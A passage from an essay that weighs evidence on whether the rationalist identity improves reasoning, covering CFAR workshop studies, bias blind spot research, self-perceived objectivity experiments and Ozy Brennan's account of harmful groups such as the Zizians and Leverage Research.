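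Differences in intelligence don't seem to explain these results. When the Center adjusted for scores on intelligence and college admission tests, the gap on the question about Jack and Anne fell only from 27 points to 24. But people chose how much of LessWrong to read, and those who read more may be people who enjoy puzzles like these, or may have seen the puzzles before. The participants in the earlier studies are also a poor comparison group, since many were students with no particular interest in the subject.

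A more serious limitation is that none of the five questions gave anyone a side to defend. They test for errors that actively open-minded thinkers avoid, but those thinkers showed as much myside bias as everyone else. One LessWrong reader said he had met some members who were impressively rational in everyday life, and about as many who would probably do very well on the survey but couldn't see their own motivated reasoning.

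### A year after a workshop

Following the same people over time avoids part of the self-selection problem. Dan Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* covers people who attended the Center's four-day workshops between February 2014 and April 2015. Of the 196 who filled in a survey shortly before their workshop, 135 filled in another about a year later.

On average, they were more satisfied with their work (by 0.36 standard deviations) and with life as a whole (0.17). They said they planned and finished projects more effectively (0.45), and that their emotions more often helped them reach their goals (0.41). Their incomes, working hours and openness to new ideas hadn't changed. The share who had discussed their own biases with someone in the past week rose slightly, from 56 to 64 per cent, but this could easily have been chance.

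The survey found no clear change in bias. Keys gave each question about bias to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards, so nobody answered it twice. The share who solved the problem about Jack and Anne was 34 per cent before and 43 per cent after, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with so few people. Participants as a group showed no significant sign of three other biases to begin with, so the survey had little chance of detecting an improvement in those. Keys says the accuracy of people's beliefs was not a focus of the study.

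The study had no control group, because the Center would have had to find people who wanted to attend and keep them away for a year. Participants might have improved without the workshop, though Keys offers some evidence against this. Conscientiousness normally rises by about 0.03 standard deviations a year at the participants' age, but theirs rose by 0.24, and people who answered the second survey later had not improved more than those who answered it sooner. The workshop may also have taught people which answers sound good, which is harder to rule out. Someone who has learned that planning for obstacles is wise may report doing more of it. A small randomised trial in 2012 also found that participants became more emotionally stable, which supports some of the benefits to well-being but is not evidence of better accuracy.

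If the gains are real, they are mostly in instrumental rationality, the kind that Landau-Taylor wanted from an identity. They also can't be credited to the identity itself, because participants learned techniques and made friends as well as spending four days among self-described rationalists.

Researchers could test this directly by offering workshop places at random, then giving everyone a table of figures on a divisive subject, with the right answer favouring their own side for half of them and the other side for the rest. The difficulty would be recruiting enough people. In Stagnaro's representative sample, people were about 9 percentage points more accurate when the answer suited them. Even if a workshop removed that bias completely, researchers would need nearly 4,000 people, reading one table each, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. If each person read ten tables,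 about 400 people might be enough, which is still three times as many as completed both of the Center's surveys.

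## How calling oneself a rationalist might make thinking worse

A workshop on reasoning could also leave people just as biased as before but more confident that they aren't. Tom might spend four days studying other people's errors, then read the next traffic report as selectively as ever and tell Maria that his training has made him less biased.

### Seeing bias in other people

The bias blind spot is the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) asked 24 Stanford students to rate how much they and the average American showed eight biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students gave themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75. Stanford students may be less biased than the average American, so the researchers asked another 30 to compare themselves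 with their classmates. These students gave themselves 5.05 and their classmates 5.85, a smaller gap in the same direction.

The students did, however, rate themselves as no less prone than their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long work will take. Pronin and colleagues think this is because such failings eventually become obvious, for example through a missed deadline. But people may never notice that they have read a report selectively.

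In another experiment, 79 of 91 students rated themselves better overall than the average Stanford student on traits such as objectivity and consideration for others. They then read that most people overrate themselves in this way. Only 19 of the 79 (24 per cent) accepted that they had done so, while 63 per cent said their ratings were accurate and 13 per cent thought they had been too modest. Some were no doubt right, but if the 91 were typical students, only about 46 of them could be in the better half, so at least 33 of the 79 had overrated themselves.

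Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, gives two main explanations, besides the wish to think well of oneself, for why people notice bias in others more than in themselves. People look for their own bias by examining their thoughts, where it mostly doesn't show. They also assume that they see things as they are, so they conclude that anyone who disagrees must be biased. Both habits could mislead a conscientious rationalist. If Tom searches his motives honestly and finds nothing wrong, he will trust his view of the speed limit more than if he had never looked.

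Intelligence doesn't seem to help. In 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found that people with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, slightly larger bias blind spots, and that people with large blind spots were generally no less biased than others. A magazine article reported this as showing that clever people are more prone to bias in general. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a LessWrong post, corrected it, noting that the original paper found cleverer people show less of most biases. But the tendency to favour one's own side has very little to do with intelligence, according to Stanovich and colleagues (2013).

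Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, tested 1,057 people in two experiments and found that, on average, they rated themselves as less prone than the average person to every bias they were asked about. This blind spot was slightly larger among people who scored higher on a test of cognitive ability (a correlation of 0.20) and on actively open-minded thinking (0.16 and 0.19). People with the traits rationalists hope to develop are therefore a little more likely than others to claim they are less biased than average.

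But the blind spot may partly come from the way researchers ask about it. Participants read that people in general show a certain bias, then rate the average person. Those who give a high rating are only repeating what they were just told, and that statement doesn't tell them how biased they themselves are. In the first experiment, 74 per cent of people rated the average respondent above the middle of the scale, while only 50 per cent rated themselves above it. Mandel and colleagues also point out that the Stanford students in the original study thought their parents were about as unbiased as they themselves were, which would be strange if people were blind only to their own biases.

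### Feeling objective and acting on it

In 2007, Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, who had also run the welfare experiments, reported that thinking oneself objective can bias judgement. Participants who first rated their agreement with five statements such as "My decision making is rational and objective" then discriminated more against women when judging job applicants. This happened among people who held stereotypes about women, or whom the researchers had subtly reminded of them. The proposed explanation is that people who feel objective assume that whatever comes into their heads must be sound.

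In *Age-Based Hiring Discrimination as a Function of Equity Norms and Self-Perceived Objectivity*, Lindner, Graser and Nosek (2014) tested the same idea with age. About 1,590 people rated a male applicant, aged either 31 or 54, for a marketing job at a trendy company. Some first answered the questions about being objective. Others answered questions about being biased, which the researchers hoped would make them more careful. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 6.

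| Questions before the decision | Applicant aged 31 | Applicant aged 54 |
|---|---|---|
| About being objective | 4.23 | 3.95 |
| About being biased | 4.18 | 3.97 |
| None | 4.00 | 4.07 |

Both sets of questions led people to favour the younger man. Lindner and colleagues suggest that both sets made people feel objective, because most participants didn't accept that they were biased. On average, 96 per cent agreed at least slightly with the statements about objectivity, but only 47 per cent agreed with the statements about bias, even though these were very mild ("My judgments are occasionally influenced by my own preconceptions", for example). In some versions, participants also read a reminder that the law forbids discrimination, which made them rate both applicants more favourably but didn't change how much they preferred the younger one.

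A weakness of this explanation is that people who answered the objectivity questions before the decision rated themselves no more objective than people who answered them afterwards, so it isn't clear that the questions changed how objective anyone felt. Perhaps answering any questions about one's own judgement affects the decision in this way, for some other reason.

The original result is also uncertain. *Effects of self-perceived objectivity on hiring decisions* describes a class project at Hiroshima University that repeated one of Uhlmann and Cohen's experiments with male students and found no significant effect. Even if the effect is real, answering five survey questions is a poor substitute for years of calling oneself a rationalist, as was reading a noun in a survey about voting. Feeling objective may plausibly make people less careful, but nobody has shown this for people who have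 built an identity around objectivity.

### Biases as ammunition

Yudkowsky raised a more specific worry in his 2007 essay "Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People", that lessons about bias could make people argue more one-sidedly by giving them more ways to dismiss what they don't want to hear. When he told his mother that experts are often overconfident, and added that she should apply this to her own views too, she said it was great and she would use it all the time. His concern drew on Taber and Lodge's finding that knowledgeable students argued more one-sidedly.

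Learning about biases could make someone's conclusions less accurate if they look for flaws mainly in evidence they dislike. Suppose Tom reads ten reports that favour the speed limit, which he doesn't want to believe, and ten equally good ones that oppose it. Each report he accepts should double the odds for its side. Before he learns about biases, he rejects four of the unwelcome reports and one of the welcome ones. That leaves nine against six, so his odds that the limit has failed go up eightfold. After a course on biases, he finds flaws in eight of the unwelcome reports but still rejects only one of the welcome ones. That leaves nine against two, and his odds go up 128-fold. If he had rejected eight on each side, his odds would have stayed the same, which is correct because the evidence was evenly balanced.

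It is unclear whether lessons about bias really do this. The similar claim about numeracy did badly in large tests, though one might have expected numeracy to be just as useful for finding fault with evidence. But accusing someone of bias is easier than doing a calculation. Tom can call any report's author biased after reading only the title, but to find a mistake in a table he has to work out the percentages.

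Yudkowsky's remedy was to teach people about one-sided scepticism before anything else. That seems sensible, but the Stanford students who had just read about a bias mostly denied having shown it. Their answers about deadlines suggest that it would work better to make errors hard to miss, for instance by having people write down their predictions and show them to others.

### From an aim to a membership

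As some LessWrong members remember it, "rationalist" in the Sequences meant someone who practises a certain skill. It has since become the usual name for the people who gathered around those essays. One member worried that people who call themselves rationalists will start asking how rationalists do things instead of how to form accurate beliefs. This member preferred "aspiring rationalist" because it reminds people that accuracy takes effort.

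Others argued against using the phrase "aspiring rationalist." They said it is too long, so people will drop the first word. They also argued that a rationalist is someone who values rationality, just as a libertarian is someone who values freedom, whether or not they are free. An "aspiring rationalist" would then be someone who hopes to start valuing rationality. Another member pointed out that guitarists don't call themselves aspiring guitarists, because you either play the guitar or you don't.

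Good reasoning is much harder to recognize than guitar playing, so people may judge whether someone is a rationalist by whether they talk and think like the rest of the group. A former employee of the Center for Applied Rationality said that many people had told him he wasn't a rationalist. He thought he fit the definition because he studied his own thinking and had used this to help people with social anxiety. He suspected that members decide by gut feeling and find reasons afterwards. He may have overestimated his results, but the dispute was hard to settle because nobody had agreed on a test.

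*Why I Am Not a Rationalist*, a post by someone who had been to a couple of LessWrong meetups, is harsher. It says that the group welcomes newcomers warmly but draws them away from other people, partly by encouraging contempt for the less rational. It also compares the community to self-help movements that blame every problem on one cause and sell a long course of treatment that never quite works. Two meetups are thin evidence for this. The replies are the most interesting evidence, because they suggest that the rationalist label had picked up practices with no obvious link to rationality, and that members themselves objected. One member's list of ways to become more involved included rewriting the Sequences for the general public and giving a university lecture, but also moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, signing one's children up for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving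 them) and joining a polyamorous community. Other members immediately asked what polyamory had to do with rationality.

Yudkowsky had expected something like this. In "Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult", another essay from 2007, he argued that a group can become cultish without a bad aim or a wicked leader, because people naturally favour their own side and admire whatever it admires. He compared the process to a house warming up in summer once someone switches off the air conditioning. On this view, a group devoted to truth has no special protection, and should be judged by how hard it works to resist this tendency.

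### Whether a rationalist can disagree

If the label "rationalist" marks membership in a group, disagreeing with the group's best-known members could put that membership at risk. One LessWrong commenter thought Yudkowsky's essays could have this effect because they often attribute opposing views to biases the reader could have avoided. A reader who still holds such a view may then feel like a failed rationalist. The commenter thought Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger with many of the same readers, did better because he tries to describe other people's views in a way they would accept.

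It is reasonable to explain an opponent's mistake once there is good evidence that it is one, but a rationalist community risks treating the explanation as the evidence. Suppose half of the people who reject an argument do so out of bias and half because they have found a real flaw. If the community attributes every rejection to bias, it dismisses the people who could have corrected it. Pronin's account suggests this mistake is easy to make, since people who think they see clearly tend to assume that those who disagree do not.

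This is one reader's impression of a writer's style, and it is weak evidence of how members treat dissenters. Ozy Brennan, a member who has written critically about the community, reports that Yudkowsky surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and has mostly stayed out of community-building. Comparing the votes on LessWrong comments for and against Yudkowsky's views would give better evidence, provided the comments were equally well argued.

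Dropping the name wouldn't solve the problem either. If every member stopped saying "rationalist", they would still read the same essays, go to the same parties and want the same people to think well of them. Outsiders would still call them rationalists. One member has tried using "rationalist" only for people who have seriously studied how to find the truth, and place names such as "Berkeley" for the social group. This has a modest advantage, because disagreeing with "Berkeley" feels less like a betrayal of reason.

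### Why harmful groups formed around the community

The most serious criticism of the community concerns a few small groups on its edges. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen with very strange beliefs, some of them apparently harmless. The best known are the Zizians, a loose group that Brennan links to six violent deaths. Criminal cases against several people were still open when the essay came out. Another was Leverage Research, an organisation that set out to build a complete theory of psychology. People who knew it said some of its teams ended up blaming their troubles on demons, a word they had first used as a metaphor.

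According to Brennan, the Sequences seem to promise that people who learn to think better can fix their lives and help save humanity. This appeals most to people whose lives badly need fixing, who may be ill, poor or cut off from their families. They find a community of ordinary people without the power to do these things, and some look for someone who claims to have it. Those with no money and nowhere else to live then find it hardest to leave.

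The community's virtues can make matters worse. Rationalists admire people who take ideas seriously, acting on whatever follows from their beliefs, and people willing to break with convention. Most people who accept a bad argument about ethics do nothing about it, so convention limits the damage, but someone with both virtues may act on it. Rationalists also learn to distrust ordinary experts, and those who can't do better on their own may defer to a more unusual authority, leaving them without the protection of society's checks or their own judgement.

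The fear that AI could soon kill everyone can also make almost any sacrifice look worthwhile. A project with a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people saves 8,000 on average, which seems to outweigh a colleague's misery or a sleepless week. But the probability is usually a guess, and the person guessing may badly want the project to matter.

Isolation then removes the people who might object. In one group, according to the essay, when a follower challenged the leader, he would consult several others and send whichever one agreed with him to talk to the follower. Suppose he asks four people, and each independently has a 25 per cent chance of taking his side. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68 per cent, so the follower would usually hear from a supporter even though most of the group thinks the leader is wrong.

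Brennan found the clearest difference between good and bad groups in how their members spent the day.

| Group | What members did | How it went |
|---|---|---|
| Benton House, an early shared home | Learned to drive and program, played prediction games | Well |
| Leverage team building a cryptocurrency | Worked towards a product | Fairly well |
| Leverage teams studying their own minds | Held sessions of up to ten hours about their thoughts and feelings | Badly |
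| Center for Applied Rationality | Tried techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each | Mostly well |

People who write a program keep finding out that they are wrong because it doesn't run, but someone with a theory about why a friend secretly resents them can still believe it after any number of conversations with that friend. This fits Kunda's point about ambiguous evidence. However, the conflict could also lead to the conversations, because people who have begun to fall out have more reason to spend ten hours discussing their feelings.

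### What ten interviews can show

The essay is based on interviews with ten people connected to the groups, as well as others who knew the community's early years. The interviewees included Brennan's former partners, former clients and the father of a friend of Brennan's child. They were probably franker with Brennan than they would have been with a stranger, but Brennan also had old loyalties to them. No one had left the Zizians who could describe the group from inside, and Brennan calls that part of the account speculative.

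Most interviewees insisted that beliefs had caused the trouble, not just pressure from a leader or lack of sleep. Brennan supports this with the case of a person accused of a killing who seems to have had little contact with the Zizians beyond reading a blog. This is some evidence that an idea can do harm without anyone there to enforce it. But people who joined a group because they loved ideas may attribute its collapse to its ideas.

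A bigger limitation is that the essay starts from groups that went wrong. Interviews can show how members came to believe in demons, but not how many other groups had the same high stakes, shared houses and long conversations without coming to harm. They also can't easily separate the effect of the rationalist label from the effects of other things these groups had in common, such as high rents and members in their twenties.

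The essay has a good deal to say in the community's favour. It describes rationalists as mostly functional and kind, and credits them with taking Covid-19 seriously early on and with being among the first to warn about AI. One resident of Benton House arrived depressed and unemployed, believed wholeheartedly in the cause, and left with skills and a career. The same beliefs that trapped some people evidently helped him. Brennan's advice is accordingly about how to live and not about what to call oneself. It includes keeping friends outside the group, getting work, housing and therapy from different places, and doing things that can visibly fail. It also recommends distrusting long chains of abstract argument, especially if they end in hurting someone. (Ten steps that are each 90 per cent likely have only a 35 per cent chance of all being right, if they are independent.)

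### The reply that rationalists already know

Scott Alexander had answered milder critics years earlier in *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls* (2017). He complained that people keep telling rationalists that nobody is perfectly rational, that expertise matters and that past attempts to rebuild society on reason ended in disaster, when rationalists worry about these things more than anyone. He had himself reviewed books about several of those failures, including Soviet planning and Le Corbusier's architecture. Many members publish lists of their mistakes, and about 20 per cent of those over 30 in a recent survey had doctorates, which is hard to reconcile with contempt for universities. He still expected the community to make terrible mistakes, but different ones from those made before.

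Some of Alexander's readers thought he had picked weak opponents. One said the writer Will Wilkinson was a better critic, and had asked whether getting the right answer to everything is the right goal. Alexander replied that he had answered Wilkinson elsewhere, and that the clumsy criticisms were the ones he encountered.

He is right that a critic should find out what a group already knows about itself. But a group can know about a mistake and still make it, as the bias blind spot suggests. When he wrote, Leverage Research had been running for years in a community that had read plenty about cults. Leverage's members presumably knew what a cult was and didn't think they were in one.

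### Comparing rationalists with similar people

One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only more interesting to read about. Critics rarely check this, which would require defining a harmful group in advance, then counting such groups among rationalists and in communities of similar age, income, mental health and living arrangements. Reasonable comparison groups would include meditation circles, political activists and people who move to the Bay Area to found companies.

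Harmful groups are so rare that even a careful count might not show whether rationalists form them more often than other people do. Suppose that over 15 years, a community of 20,000 rationalists has had six harmful groups and a comparison community of 100,000 has had 20. The yearly rate is then 2 groups per 100,000 people for the rationalists and 1.3 for the others, or 1.5 times as high for the rationalists. But with so few groups, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 3.7. Researchers would do better to count something more common, such as how many members lose touch with their outside friends or feel unable to leave.

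The effect on members' thinking is easier to test, because it doesn't depend on rare disasters. Researchers could write arguments that contain a definite mistake, then vary whether the conclusion supports or contradicts something most rationalists believe, for instance about AI. Mahoney's behaviourist reviewers were much more likely to notice his accidental mistake when they disliked the results. Researchers could measure this difference among LessWrong members, then compare it with the difference among economists or environmental campaigners who judge arguments about their own group's favourite beliefs. A much smaller difference among the rationalists would suggest that loyalty biases them less than it biases most groups, and a larger one would suggest that it biases them more.

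Even if self-described rationalists reasoned better or worse than other people, that wouldn't show that the label was responsible, since unusually fair-minded or unusually stubborn people may be drawn to it. To find out, researchers would have to test new readers of LessWrong when they arrive and again a few years later, and compare those who had come to call themselves rationalists with those who had read just as much but hadn't.
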